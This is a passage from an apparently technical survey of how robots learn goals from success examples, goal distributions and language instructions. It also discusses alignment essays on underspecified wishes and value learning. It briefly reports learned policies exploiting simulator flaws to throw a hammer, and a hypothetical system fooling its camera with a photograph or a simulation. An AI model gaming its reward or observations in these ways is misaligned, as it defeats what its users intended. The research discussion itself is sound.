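F(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(e = 1|s) + γ × (average of F at the next step)

For the "now" part, the formula needs an average over states that solve the task, and the success examples are a sample of such states. (This substitution assumes that the user came across each state about as often as the robot does.) For the "later" part, the classifier's own ratio at the next step, w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)), takes the place of F. This gives three terms to maximise:

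(1 − γ) × average over success examples of log C(s, a)
+ average over the robot's data of γw log C(s, a)
+ average over the robot's data of log(1 − C(s, a))

The first term raises C for the success examples. Since the examples include no actions, the current policy supplies them. The last term lowers C for everything the robot has done. The middle term partly offsets this, more strongly when the next state is more promising. If C at the next step is 0.2, then w is 0.25. With γ = 0.99, the middle and last terms balance when C / (1 − C) is 0.2475, slightly below 0.25. In this way, an estimate of future success passes backwards from the open drawer to the pull, the grip and the reach, losing 1 per cent at each step.

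The final loss also omits a constant from the derivation, the share of the user's states in which the task was solved. This multiplies every ratio by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. However, the trained ratio is only proportional to the probability of success.

### A reward that nobody wrote

An ideal classifier satisfies this equation:

C / (1 − C) = (1 − γ) p(e = 1|s) + γ × (average of C′ / (1 − C′))

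where C′ is the classifier's output at the next step. An ordinary critic satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which has the same shape:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (average of Q at the next step)

The ratio C / (1 − C) replaces Q, and (1 − γ) p(e = 1|s) replaces the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the expected updates match those of value iteration, a standard algorithm, with that reward. The method therefore converges, but the proof covers only problems small enough to store a separate value for every state and action, which excludes neural networks.

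The agent therefore behaves as if someone had written a reward function that scores each state in proportion to the probability that the state solves the task. The success examples and the robot's own data together determine that probability, so nobody has to calculate it. A user who supplies examples still ends up with a reward function, but can't read it in advance or check it line by line, as they could with the drawer formula.

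Learning from a single success example is also equivalent to goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. With one example, F becomes the discounted probability of being in that state, which C-learning estimates. The algorithms differ in practice, since recursive classification trains a policy for one task, while C-learning trains one that accepts any goal. Eysenbach and colleagues first tried adapting C-learning to sets of success examples. On a pushing task, this version earned an average return of about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for the method they developed instead.

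### What recursive classification could do

The main experiments used seven simulated tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a puck, lifting an object, closing a box, moving an object between bins, opening a door and hammering a nail. Each task had 200 success examples and a hand-written reward, which the experimenters used only to measure results. Recursive classification beat every earlier method, including VICE, on all seven tasks. None of the earlier methods made any progress on hammering or moving an object between bins. But for the bin task, Eysenbach and colleagues had to change how the algorithm combined the predictions of two classifiers, because the usual way gave values that were too low.

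Some tasks needed far fewer examples. About 100 were enough for simple reaching, 20 for pushing, and one for the drawer. The drawer examples showed the gripper on the handle as well as the open drawer, so they gave some guidance about how to open it.

Three more tasks used camera images. In one, the robot had to reach for a red object whose size changed in every episode. The robot could not resize the object, so it could not reproduce any of the success examples exactly, and aiming for one stored state would not have been enough. Recursive classification learned the task, while the earlier methods made slower progress. In another, the robot had to clear an object off a table, and only recursive classification made progress. The experimenters made the success examples for that task by deleting the object from the simulated scene, so nobody had to clear the table to produce them.

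The method failed when the examples came from random points in full demonstrations, because it then treated intermediate states as successes too. Adding known failures made no difference to hammering and made door opening worse.

Eysenbach and colleagues list two limits. First, the classifier is poorly calibrated, so its probabilities are often wrong even when the resulting policy works well. A robot therefore shouldn't use them to decide, for instance, whether the drawer is likely enough to open that it should try. Second, neither recursive classification nor any of the earlier methods could learn the seven main tasks from images. The successful image tasks were much simpler and used an image encoder with random weights, because training the encoder often made the results worse.

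### Helping the agent find its first success

Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* that an example of a loaded dishwasher doesn't show the long sequence of actions that loaded it. Their method, VPACE, adds success examples for simple skills such as reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing. Each skill has its own policy, as does the main task, and a scheduler switches between these policies within a training episode. The robot may spend part of an episode trying to grasp a drawer's handle and the next part trying to open the drawer. Every policy learns from all of this experience, but only the main task's policy is used after training.

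The more varied experience caused a new problem. The critic began to assign some unfamiliar states a higher value than the success examples themselves, and the policy headed for those states instead of the goal. In one case it gripped two blocks at once, and in another it almost inserted the wrong block. No state should be worth more than being finished already, so VPACE adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

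λ × max(Q(s, a) − Q_max, 0)²

Q_max is the average value of the success examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term stops values from falling too low. The penalty made a clear difference in the harder block tasks but neither helped nor hurt in simpler ones.

Ablett and colleagues tested VPACE on 19 simulated tasks and two tasks with a real robot arm. The arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200, using 50 examples for each task and each skill. Collecting all the examples took less than a minute. Without the extra skills and the penalty, the same learning method solved neither task. The robot tracked the drawer and door with printed markers rather than learning from raw images, so this result doesn't show whether VPACE overcomes the problem with images that Eysenbach and colleagues reported.

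In simulation, using 100 examples instead of 200 made little difference, but with only 10, performance on a precise insertion task fell sharply. Adding full demonstrations to the examples lowered the agent's best performance. Ablett and colleagues suspect that the agent earned the same reward for matching an intermediate state as for finishing, and so had less reason to finish. The agent did worst with a true success signal of 1 or 0, never inserting the block or restacking two blocks.

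These experiments also cast doubt on the details of recursive classification. Ablett and colleagues compared it with SQIL, an older and simpler method that gives the critic a reward of 1 for success examples and 0 for everything else. SQIL almost always did better, although in the 2021 experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues it had made progress on only the two easiest of the seven tasks. Part of that earlier gap may arise because they estimated values from ten steps ahead as well as one for their own method but not for SQIL. This substantially improved recursive classification on pushing and drawer opening. Both methods train the critic directly on the examples, as did the best method in each set of experiments, so the evidence for that general approach is stronger than the evidence for recursive classification's particular loss.

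The hammering result also needs some caution, because when Ablett and colleagues ran the same simulated task, some of their policies scored well by exploiting flaws in the simulator to throw the hammer. They had to change how the simulated hand moved to get more realistic behaviour.

### Success classifiers in 2026

Several robot-learning papers from 2026 still train a classifier to supply the reward. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, including plugging in a memory module, because success looks so different from one task to the next. Each classifier estimates the probability of success from images taken by a camera on the robot's wrist. The robot receives a reward of 1 when that estimate exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise. The image-processing network was trained in advance and stays fixed, so only a small part of each classifier has to be trained to recognize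 success.

*GroundedDream* (2026) uses classifiers to judge attempts that a world model has imagined, so the robot can practise without moving. In simulated tests, the classifier judged 468 of 500 attempts correctly. It missed only 8 of the 276 real successes but accepted 24 of the 224 failures, or about one in nine. Each accepted failure rewards the policy for failing and makes the imagined success rate look too high. *GroundedDream* therefore measures its final results with the simulator's own success signal and with trials on real robots.

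These classifiers learn from attempts labelled as successes or failures, instead of from success examples alone. For each real-robot task, *GroundedDream* had 80 recorded attempts and used 50 to train the classifier, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it. Such recordings include the robot's own near misses, which a random policy would rarely produce. But a person or program has to judge every attempt, and the robot must already succeed at least occasionally.

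*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applies the backward-passing idea to the same kind of data. Each attempt ends with a label of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the reward at every earlier step is the estimated probability that the attempt will succeed. Training moves the network's estimate at each step toward its estimate at the next step, much as in recursive classification, but starts from the labels on finished attempts rather than from examples that a user collected in advance.

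The robot can also produce its own examples as it learns. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) keeps a simple success-or-failure reward and adds a bonus for staying close to the robot's earlier successful attempts and away from its failed ones. Robots learned much faster with the bonus. The paper proves that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if actions always have predictable results. It also reports large improvements on real robots, even though their actions don't always have predictable results.

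## What do example outcomes leave undecided?

A robot could reproduce the scene in a photograph exactly and still not do what its user wants, because the photograph includes details that don't matter and leaves out some that do. More examples of success remove some of this ambiguity, but assumptions in the training method have to resolve the rest.

### One picture says too much and too little

A goal photograph includes details the user may not care about. If it shows the robot's arm above the cabinet, the robot has to put its arm back there to match the picture exactly. If the user took the picture in the morning, the evening light will count as a mismatch that the robot can't correct. The picture also leaves out things the user does care about. If they want a spoon put away in the drawer, the picture shows a closed drawer, which looks the same whether or not the spoon is inside.

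Batra and colleagues compare five ways of telling a robot how to rearrange a room. Each has its own gap:

| Goal format | What the robot receives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Coordinates for the objects to be moved | Every object not on the list |
| Image | A picture of the finished scene | Hidden objects, and what is inside what |
| Language | A description of the finished scene | Which of several fitting arrangements to choose |
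| Experience | Time to explore the finished scene before someone disturbs it | Which of its features matter |
| Predicate | Formal conditions, such as `on(plate1, table1)` | Anything the conditions do not mention |

Several pictures from well-chosen angles can fill some of the gaps in a single image, though no angle shows the inside of a closed drawer. For the experience format, Batra and colleagues suggest also letting the robot explore scenes that do not meet the goal, so it can learn which differences matter.

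All five formats describe the end of the task, and the proposal deliberately leaves the states in between unspecified. A robot could knock a glass off the counter on its way to the drawer, and if the glass landed outside the frame, the result would still match the photograph. Batra and colleagues address this in their scoring by adding a "do no harm" test, which might check that no unrelated object has moved. A robot that fails the test scores zero, however well it did the rest. Because the test is part of the evaluation, the experimenters can hold the robot to a requirement that its goal picture doesn't convey.

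Being close to the goal state may not be enough either. In *Wish You Were Here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) trained robot arms on tasks such as plugging in an audio cable, where the plug can be very near its goal position but still outside the socket. They therefore kept a collection of final states from successful attempts, picked one as the goal for each new episode, and added to the collection whenever the robot succeeded.

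A picture can also match when the thing itself is missing. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, discuss a system that has to put a sandwich in a room and has one goal state, G, in which a real sandwich is there. A printed photograph of a sandwich, held up to the camera, could produce the same image. They suggest scoring a state S by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

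where φ is an encoding that helps to predict future observations as well as describe the current one. The real sandwich and the printed one would then have different encodings, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. This stops working if the system can control everything its camera will ever show, for example by connecting itself to a simulation.

Another option is to ask the user. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (Costinescu and Burschka, 2025) describes a program that compares the scene before and after a single demonstration, because the final state alone doesn't show which of its features are part of the goal. When someone pours milk into a bowl, the bowl fills and the carton empties, but an accidental knock may also move the bowl. The program asks which objects matter, which of their changed properties matter, and how much each may vary. In the example,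 the goal became any container for liquids holding between 0.28 and 0.32 litres. That took ten questions, and more may be needed as the number of objects, properties and limits grows. The program also asks only about what changed, so it never asks about a glass that was upright before and after the demonstration, although the user presumably wants it to stay upright.

### Describing the goal as a distribution

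Instead of asking, a program can measure how much each feature varies across several success examples. *DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) replaces the goal state with a *goal distribution*, which assigns a probability density p_g(s) to every state s. The reward is the logarithm of that density, so it is higher in states that are typical of success. The policy takes the distribution as an input, so one policy can serve many tasks, as with goal photographs.

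The simplest version is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Leaving out constants, its reward is

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

where μ is the average of the success examples and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each part of the state varies and which parts vary together. Suppose that the drawer is open by 30 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the cup's position has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. A 1-centimetre error in the drawer's position then costs ½ × (1/0.5)² = 2 points. The same error in the cup's position costs 0.00125 points, so the robot can practically ignore the cup, although nobody told it to.

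The covariance matrix can also express relationships between coordinates. If a robot has to pack items into a box, the items can be anywhere in the room as long as they are in the box. No single goal state can convey this. In a set of examples with the box in different places, the items' coordinates change along with the box's, so the fitted distribution rewards keeping them together.

*Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020) shows that the older kinds of goal are special cases of goal distributions. A single goal state is a distribution with all its probability at one point, and a set of equally acceptable states is a uniform distribution over that set.

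Nasiriany and colleagues fitted distributions to 30 to 50 success examples in three simulated tasks: moving a red block into a box while ignoring three other blocks, moving an object to any one of four places, and moving a robot's hand to a position in camera images that also contained distractions. The robot often did as well as it did with the true reward. VICE, which retrains a success classifier as the policy learns, often failed to learn at all, perhaps because it was designed for hundreds or thousands of examples. In longer tasks, such as moving four blocks into a box in turn, their method also did much better than hindsight relabelling, but only their method had examples of each intermediate step.

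How well a distribution captures the goal depends on its shape. A Gaussian gives the highest reward to the average of the example states. If the cup is at the left end of the counter in half of the pictures and at the right end in the other half, the robot gets the most reward for putting it in the middle, where no picture shows it. A mixture of Gaussians avoids this, and Nasiriany and colleagues used one for the task with four acceptable places. In principle, a goal distribution can represent any reward r(s) that depends only on the state, by making p_g(s) proportional to e^{r(s)}. The chosen family of distributions determines which of these reward functions the examples can express.

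The goal can also depend on the choice of cutoff and units. When fitting a Gaussian, Nasiriany and colleagues set every entry of Σ⁻¹ with an absolute value below 0.25 to zero, to remove weak patterns. In the example above, the drawer's entry is 4 and the cup's is 0.0025, so only the drawer would count towards the goal. If the same positions were measured in millimetres, both entries would fall below 0.25 and the robot would have no goal.

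The examples can also add requirements the user didn't intend. If the user never moved the cup between photographs, its position hardly varies, so the fitted distribution makes that position part of the goal.

### Why success examples can't rank two ways of succeeding

Sometimes a state, as the robot observes it, solves the task only some of the time. Suppose the task is to put a book away on either of two shelves, and the camera can't see whether the book is stable enough to stay there. The robot should prefer the more reliable shelf. Eysenbach and colleagues show that success examples alone cannot identify it, using Bayes' rule:

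p(e = 1|s) = p(s|e = 1) × p(e = 1) / p(s)

The left side is the probability that state s solves the task. On the right, p(s|e = 1) is how common s is among the successes, p(e = 1) is the share of all the user's state visits that were successes, and p(s) is the share of all those state visits that were to s. The success examples reveal only the first of these three terms.

Suppose the user supplies 200 success examples, 100 with the book on the upper shelf and 100 with it on the lower one. They came from 2,000 state visits, so p(e = 1) is 0.1. The table shows two histories that could have produced these examples. In both, the remaining 1,000 visits were to states with the book on neither shelf, and none succeeded.

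| | Successes | Visits, history A | Success rate, history A | Visits, history B | Success rate, history B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper shelf | 100 | 200 (10%) | 50% | 800 (40%) | 12.5% |
| Lower shelf | 100 | 800 (40%) | 12.5% | 200 (10%) | 50% |

The upper shelf is four times as reliable as the other shelf in history A and a quarter as reliable in history B, but the user provides the same 200 examples in both. Collecting 20,000 examples wouldn't help distinguish the histories, because the examples would still be split evenly between the shelves. The user would have to record how often they tried each shelf, including the failures.

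Without that record, a learning method has to assume something about p(s). Recursive classification, which trains one network to predict future success, assumes that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the robot's own data. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, earlier methods such as VICE make the same assumption without stating it. The assumption can easily be wrong. For example, a person tidying a room might mostly use shelves at eye level, while a small robot mostly reaches the ones near the floor. The robot's data then contain few states with objects on high shelves, so the formula divides by a small number and makes the high shelves look better, even if they are much harder for the robot to reach. Still, recursive classification worked in experiments that violated the assumption.

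Goal distributions avoid dividing by p(s), but they give a different answer. Their reward depends on p(s|e = 1), which is one half for each shelf in both histories, so the robot has no reason to prefer either shelf. In general, this reward is higher for states that the user visited often, as well as for states that reliably solve the task. Conkey and Hermans treat the density of a goal distribution as proportional to the probability that a state meets the goal, which is true only if every state was equally common to begin with.

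The difficulty disappears if every state clearly either solves the task or doesn't. If the task is to open a drawer, a state with the drawer open solves it no matter how often the user opened the drawer, so every correctly labelled example has a success rate of 100 per cent. The only remaining uncertainty is which other states also solve the task.

### Preparing for the worst case

Eysenbach and colleagues also consider *robust example-based control*, which makes no assumption about the user's visits. The policy must perform as well as possible under the least favourable history of visits that fits the examples.

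Write q(s) for p(s|e = 1), ρ(s) for the share of discounted time that the robot's policy spends in state s, and u(s) for the user's unknown share of visits to s. By Bayes' rule, the robot's probability of success is

V = p(e = 1) × Σ ρ(s)q(s) / u(s)

where Σ adds over all states. An imaginary adversary chooses u to make V as small as possible, and the values of u must add up to one. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the minimum directly:

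(Σ √(ρq))² = (Σ √(ρq/u) × √u)² ≤ (Σ ρq/u) × (Σ u) = Σ ρq/u

The two ends are equal when u is proportional to √(ρq), so the lowest value the adversary can reach is

V_min = p(e = 1) × (Σ √(ρq))²

This has a simple link to the *squared Hellinger distance*, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is H² = Σ(√ρ − √q)², which equals 2 − 2Σ√(ρq). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. Substituting it gives

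V_min = p(e = 1) × (1 − ½H²)²

The paper's lemma gives the minimum as 1 − ½H², omitting the square and the factor p(e = 1), although the appendix derives the full expression before simplifying it. The best policy is the same either way, because p(e = 1) is fixed and squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers. But the shorter formula is not the probability of success. For a robot that only uses the upper shelf, it gives 0.71, whereas the full expression gives 0.05.

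In the book example, a robot that spends all its time with the book on the upper shelf is guaranteed a success rate of 5 per cent. With an 80–20 split between the shelves the guarantee rises to 9 per cent, and with an even split it reaches 10 per cent. (The derivation lets the adversary imply a success rate above 100 per cent for a shelf the robot never uses. Ruling that out raises the first figure to about 5.3 per cent.)

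The robust policy therefore tries to visit each kind of success as often as it appears among the examples. This protects it if some examples later turn out to be wrong, but it also makes its behavior depend on the proportions of the examples, which the user may not have thought about. If 180 of the 200 pictures showed the upper shelf because the light was better there, a robot following this policy would use that shelf nine times out of ten.

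Recursive classification may behave in roughly this way without modification, provided that the robot keeps collecting data. Eysenbach and colleagues tested it on a simple navigation task with two groups of success examples. When the agent trained on a fixed set of data spread evenly over the area, it went straight to the nearer group. When it regularly added data from its current policy, it learned to visit both, because frequent visits to one group made those states more common in the data and so lowered their estimated value. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the supporting proof is weak. It assumes that the agent could spend every moment in a successful state, and it doesn't show that training would arrive at the robust policy.

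### When more examples narrow the goal

A learner can still infer a lot from success examples about which states belong to the goal, if it knows how the user chose them. Suppose there are two possible goals, both of which require the middle drawer to be open. The broad goal allows the cup to be anywhere on the counter, while the narrow one requires it to be on the left third. Four photographs that all show the cup on the left third fit both goals.

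Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*, explain why the photographs nevertheless favour the narrow goal. If the user picked them at random from all acceptable states, the probability of getting any particular n examples is

p(examples|h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

where |h| is the size of the set of states that goal h allows. The broad goal allows three times as many states, so each photograph is three times less likely under it. After four photographs, the evidence favours the narrow goal by 3⁴, or 81 to 1. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call this the *size principle*, and they use it to explain how people can learn a concept from a few positive examples. If the cup really could be anywhere, four pictures in a row with it on the left would be a suspicious coincidence.

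Prior beliefs can outweigh this for a while. If a learner initially treats the broad goal as 100 times as likely as the narrow one, it will still slightly favor the broad goal after four photographs, by 100 to 81. After a fifth photograph with the cup on the left, it will favor the narrow goal by 243 to 100.

The argument assumes that the examples are sampled at random from the acceptable states. A user who opens the drawer and takes five pictures without touching the cup has not sampled this way, so the cup's position is not evidence for either goal. A learner that applies the size principle anyway will become more confident in the wrong goal with every picture. It would be better for the user to move the cup deliberately, since one picture with the cup on the right rules out the narrow goal.

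An older result shows that without any assumption about how examples are sampled, a learner may never settle on the right answer. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner could identify a language from grammatical sentences alone, but his argument applies to sets of any kind. The learner sees an endless sequence of members of the set, in which every member eventually appears, and guesses the set after each one. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every set in a collection that contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set.

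To see why, suppose the possible arrangements of the kitchen are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, without end, and the goal may allow any finite group of them, or all of them. A teacher shows the learner arrangement 1 over and over. If the learner can identify finite goals, it must eventually guess "only 1". The teacher then alternates between 1 and 2 until the learner guesses "only 1 and 2", then adds 3, and continues this way forever. The full sequence includes every arrangement, so the right answer is "all of them", but the learner never settles on it. Examples of unacceptable arrangements would solve this particular problem, because the learner could guess "all of them" until it saw one, then switch to a finite group.

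Gold's theorem is compatible with the size principle because it requires the learner to succeed for every order of examples, including orders designed to mislead it, and does not cover random samples. The theorem also assumes an unlimited range of goals. With a finite list of possible goals, the learner can guess the smallest one that fits the examples, and it will eventually be right. But until a picture shows the cup somewhere else, this rule also treats having the cup on the left as part of the goal.

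### Requirements nobody thinks to include

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, worry mainly about requirements so obvious that nobody thinks to give an example of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The device is not intelligent and can produce the outcome in any physically possible way. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building identifies her with a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The device fulfils the request through a gas main explosion that hurls her body into the air.

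If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible, because the user also cares about her health and state of mind, the family dog, and anyone who might die in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The user in this story asks to maximize a distance, which is closer to a reward function than to a success example. A picture of the mother standing unhurt on the pavement would have excluded both deaths. But it would also match a rescue that killed somebody outside the frame, just as the drawer photograph matches a kitchen with a broken glass on the floor. Such omissions matter more when the system has more ways to produce the outcome. The Outcome Pump can use any possible sequence of events, whereas a robot arm with a few hours of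 training has only a few ways to open a drawer.

In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky writes that the essay is about how much information a system's goals would have to contain, and that it does not claim AI systems would be unable to understand human values. Critics reply that a model able to judge outcomes well could supply much of that information, so people would not have to write it down.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers whether a system could learn human values from outcomes labelled good or bad. Suppose the good outcomes all contain happy people and the bad ones all contain suffering people. The labels would fit a simple rule that human-shaped things are valuable if they look happy. A system following this rule might build animatronic puppets that imitate happiness. Preventing this would require training data that includes such puppets with a low rating, and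 Soares thinks it quite plausible that nobody would think of adding them.

To illustrate the problem, he retells a well-known story about a classifier that seemed to recognise tanks hidden among trees. It had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day. Taylor and colleagues cite the same 1992 source for a version in which the network had to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. Both papers call the story a parable, and it is poor evidence of a real failure. Taylor and colleagues also report a first-hand account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory learned to identify insects on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy by using the size of the air bubbles, which depended on the day the slide was made.

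*Reward modelling* trains a model on human feedback to supply the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) bases this approach on the more optimistic assumption that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough, given a large enough model and the right training algorithm. It compares this to image recognition, where networks learn to tell cats from dogs without anyone defining the difference. The comparison helps with ideas that are hard to define but easy to illustrate, though it doesn't answer Soares's objection about outcomes that are entirely missing from the data.

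### Recognising an ambiguous case

A system might instead detect when its examples don't settle a question, and ask a person. Taylor and colleagues describe a framework called KWIK ("knows what it knows") in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. It answers only when all those hypotheses give the same answer, and otherwise asks. The robot trained on brass-handled middle drawers would keep both possible goals, so it would stop and ask when it first saw a brass handle on the top drawer.

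When Taylor and colleagues reviewed methods of this kind in 2016, efficient ones were known only for simple families of hypotheses. The main guarantees also require one of the hypotheses to be correct. Neural networks, by contrast, tend to give confident answers in unfamiliar cases.

A set of examples leaves an enormous number of details open, and Soares raises the further problem of choosing which ones to ask about. A system could spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and only ask whether happy people need to have brains after its operators had lost interest. To ask the important questions first, it would already need a good deal of information about what people care about.

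The system could also stay close to the examples. Taylor and colleagues call this learning a *conservative concept* and illustrate it with a machine that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and has to make more screwdrivers. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make. The narrowest possible rule accepts only the original 10,000, and the machine can't copy any of them perfectly, so it can't make anything. A conservative concept would lie between these two rules and lead to fairly ordinary screwdrivers.

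One definition they suggest is to accept only unambiguously positive cases, which would make this problem depend on detecting ambiguity. They are not sure there is a single natural idea of conservatism. In the drawer example, a conservative concept should exclude tearing the drawer out of the cabinet. It might also exclude moving the cup, even when that would be harmless because the user didn't mind where the cup went, and this would sometimes stop the robot from doing the job.

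### Learning from the way things already are

A robot may be able to infer some of the missing requirements before it does anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so the place's current state reflects what they want. If an intact vase stands in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care to walk around it.

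Their algorithm looks for preferences that would make the current state likely. If θ stands for the person's preferences and s₀ for the state the robot finds, then

p(s₀|θ) = the sum of p(history|θ) over every history that ends in s₀

Suppose somebody who doesn't care about the vase has a 20 per cent chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, and somebody who cares always avoids it. After ten crossings, the vase would be intact only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰) if the person didn't care. Finding it intact is therefore about nine times as likely if the person cares.

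Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated grid worlds. In one, the robot was rewarded only for reaching a door, and the shortest route went through a vase. A robot that followed only this reward broke the vase, while one that also used the inferred preferences went around it. In another, the robot had no stated task. It inferred from the apples already in a basket that the person wanted apples collected, and carried on collecting them.

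The method failed when the vase was too far away for the person to reach in the time considered. The vase would have been intact whether or not the person cared about it, so its condition was no evidence of their preferences. This limits the method as an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry most about actions that people would never take or even think of. Nobody has had the opportunity to fill a town with smiling puppets, so the absence of puppets is little evidence of whether people want them. The algorithm also needs information about how the environment works, which features might matter and roughly how long the person has been acting there. This information is much harder to supply for a real kitchen than for a grid world.

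Even when people's past choices clearly show what they prefer, those preferences can conflict with a new task. For example, a robot is asked to open the middle drawer, which was closed when it arrived, probably because someone prefers it that way. The designer still has to decide how much weight to give the old arrangement against the new request.

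## How does an instruction become an objective, and what does it leave open?

The sentence "open the middle drawer" contains nothing about motors, pixels or millimetres, so something has to connect its words to the cabinet and to the movements of a robot arm. Designers can train a policy that takes the sentence as an input, or train a model that scores how well behaviour matches it. They can also have a language model turn the sentence into reward code or a formal goal, or give it to an agent built on a language model to carry out. The words get their meaning from a different source in each case.

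| Route | What happens to the sentence | What supplies the meaning of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with the sentence as input | It selects among behaviours the policy has learned | Demonstrations paired with sentences |
| Learned judge | It sets the standard for the reward | States or videos paired with sentences and scores |
| Reward code or formal goal | It becomes a program | A language model's choice of variables and thresholds |
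| Language-model agent | It guides each decision directly | The model's training, largely on text that people wrote |

### Policies that take the sentence as an input

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, built a small policy of the first kind, with 48.9 million parameters. It learns by imitating demonstrations, each paired with a sentence. A language encoder turns the sentence into a list of numbers, which adjusts 48 learned queries that pick out information from each camera image. The policy therefore summarises the same scene differently for an instruction about a drawer than for one about a bowl. Another network uses the summary, the sentence and the arm's position to produce the next dozen movements.

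To see how much the instruction affected the summary, the researchers kept the image fixed and swapped in another task's instruction. The summary changed by 49.7 per cent in the version that passed on 48 selected pieces of each image, but by only 5.4 per cent in a version that passed on all 256. Success on LIBERO-Goal was 95.8 per cent with the selected pieces and 55.8 per cent with all of them.

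A policy like this learns what "open" means from what people did when the instruction contained that word, without anyone defining it. If every demonstrator pulled the drawer all the way out, the policy will tend to do the same.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version with a learned constant in place of the instruction and tested it on LIBERO's four sets of ten tasks. Success fell from 95.8 to 9.2 per cent on LIBERO-Goal, but by at most 11.2 percentage points on the other three sets.

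The difference comes from what the camera shows. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share a scene, so an image of the closed cabinet fits "open the middle drawer" as well as it fits the other nine instructions. In the other sets, the scene largely gives the task away. Without a sentence, the policy can only learn an average over the possible tasks:

p(a|o) = Σ p(a|o, κ) × p(κ|o)

Here o is what the robot observes, κ is a task, and the sum runs over all tasks. If the scene identifies the task, p(κ|o) is close to 1 for that task and omitting the instruction makes little difference. In LIBERO-Goal, p(κ|o) is about one tenth for every task, so the policy in effect picks one at random. If it picks correctly one time in ten and then succeeds 95.8 per cent of the time, its success rate would be 9.6 per cent, close to the measured 9.2 per cent.

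On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 tasks for two-armed robots in which each scene identifies its task, removing the instruction raised the success rate from 75.8 to 78.5 per cent. Chen and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so this small gain may be due to chance, but the collapse on LIBERO-Goal is far too large to explain that way.

A high score on most of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy follows language, and training on such scenes does little to make it depend on the words. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robots and other embodied agents in general in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, noting that better perception or more robot data can also explain a gain that researchers credit to language. Of the 105 papers they reviewed, 85 included a comparison that separated the claimed contribution of language from its main alternative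 explanation. LIBERO-Goal is also the closest of the four sets to an ordinary kitchen, where a robot can't tell just by looking which of a cabinet's three closed drawers the user wants.

### A judge trained on completed instructions

Imitation needs demonstrations. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, needed only examples of finished work. Their system, AGILE, trains a judge and a policy together in a simple grid world with coloured blocks:

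1. The judge trains on instructions paired with states that satisfy them, labelled 1.
2. The policy attempts various instructions, and the states it visits go to the judge with the label 0.
3. The policy earns a reward of 1 in any state that the judge rates as more likely than not to satisfy the instruction.

This resembles VICE, the success classifier that keeps retraining, but the instruction lets one judge cover many tasks. As in VICE, the policy's own successes get labeled 0, as failures. To reduce this mislabeling, AGILE ranks the policy's states by the judge's score and uses only the lowest-scoring quarter as failures. When the researchers kept a larger share, training started faster but later deteriorated.

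One set of 990 instructions concerned positions, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The policy succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as the best policy trained with a programmed reward (99.9 per cent). When the researchers held back a tenth of the instructions during training, it did equally well on those. But it needed more than 100,000 examples to perform at its best, and with 8,000 it succeeded only 60 per cent of the time.

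Even these instructions were ambiguous, because a block in the top right corner could arguably count as "above" one in the bottom left. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that "above" would mean the square immediately above, and the judge learned this meaning from examples that followed the rule. A learned judge spares the designer from writing the rule as code, but somebody still has to choose examples that fit one meaning or another.

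Another set of tasks had no written reward function. The agent had to arrange blocks into shapes, following 36 instructions that about 390 million states could satisfy. The judge was shown 100,000 of those states, or about one in 3,900. People checked the final states of 200 attempts and accepted 58 per cent. The rate was 92 per cent with four blocks on the grid but 24 per cent with eight, because the four blocks of the other colour got in the way.

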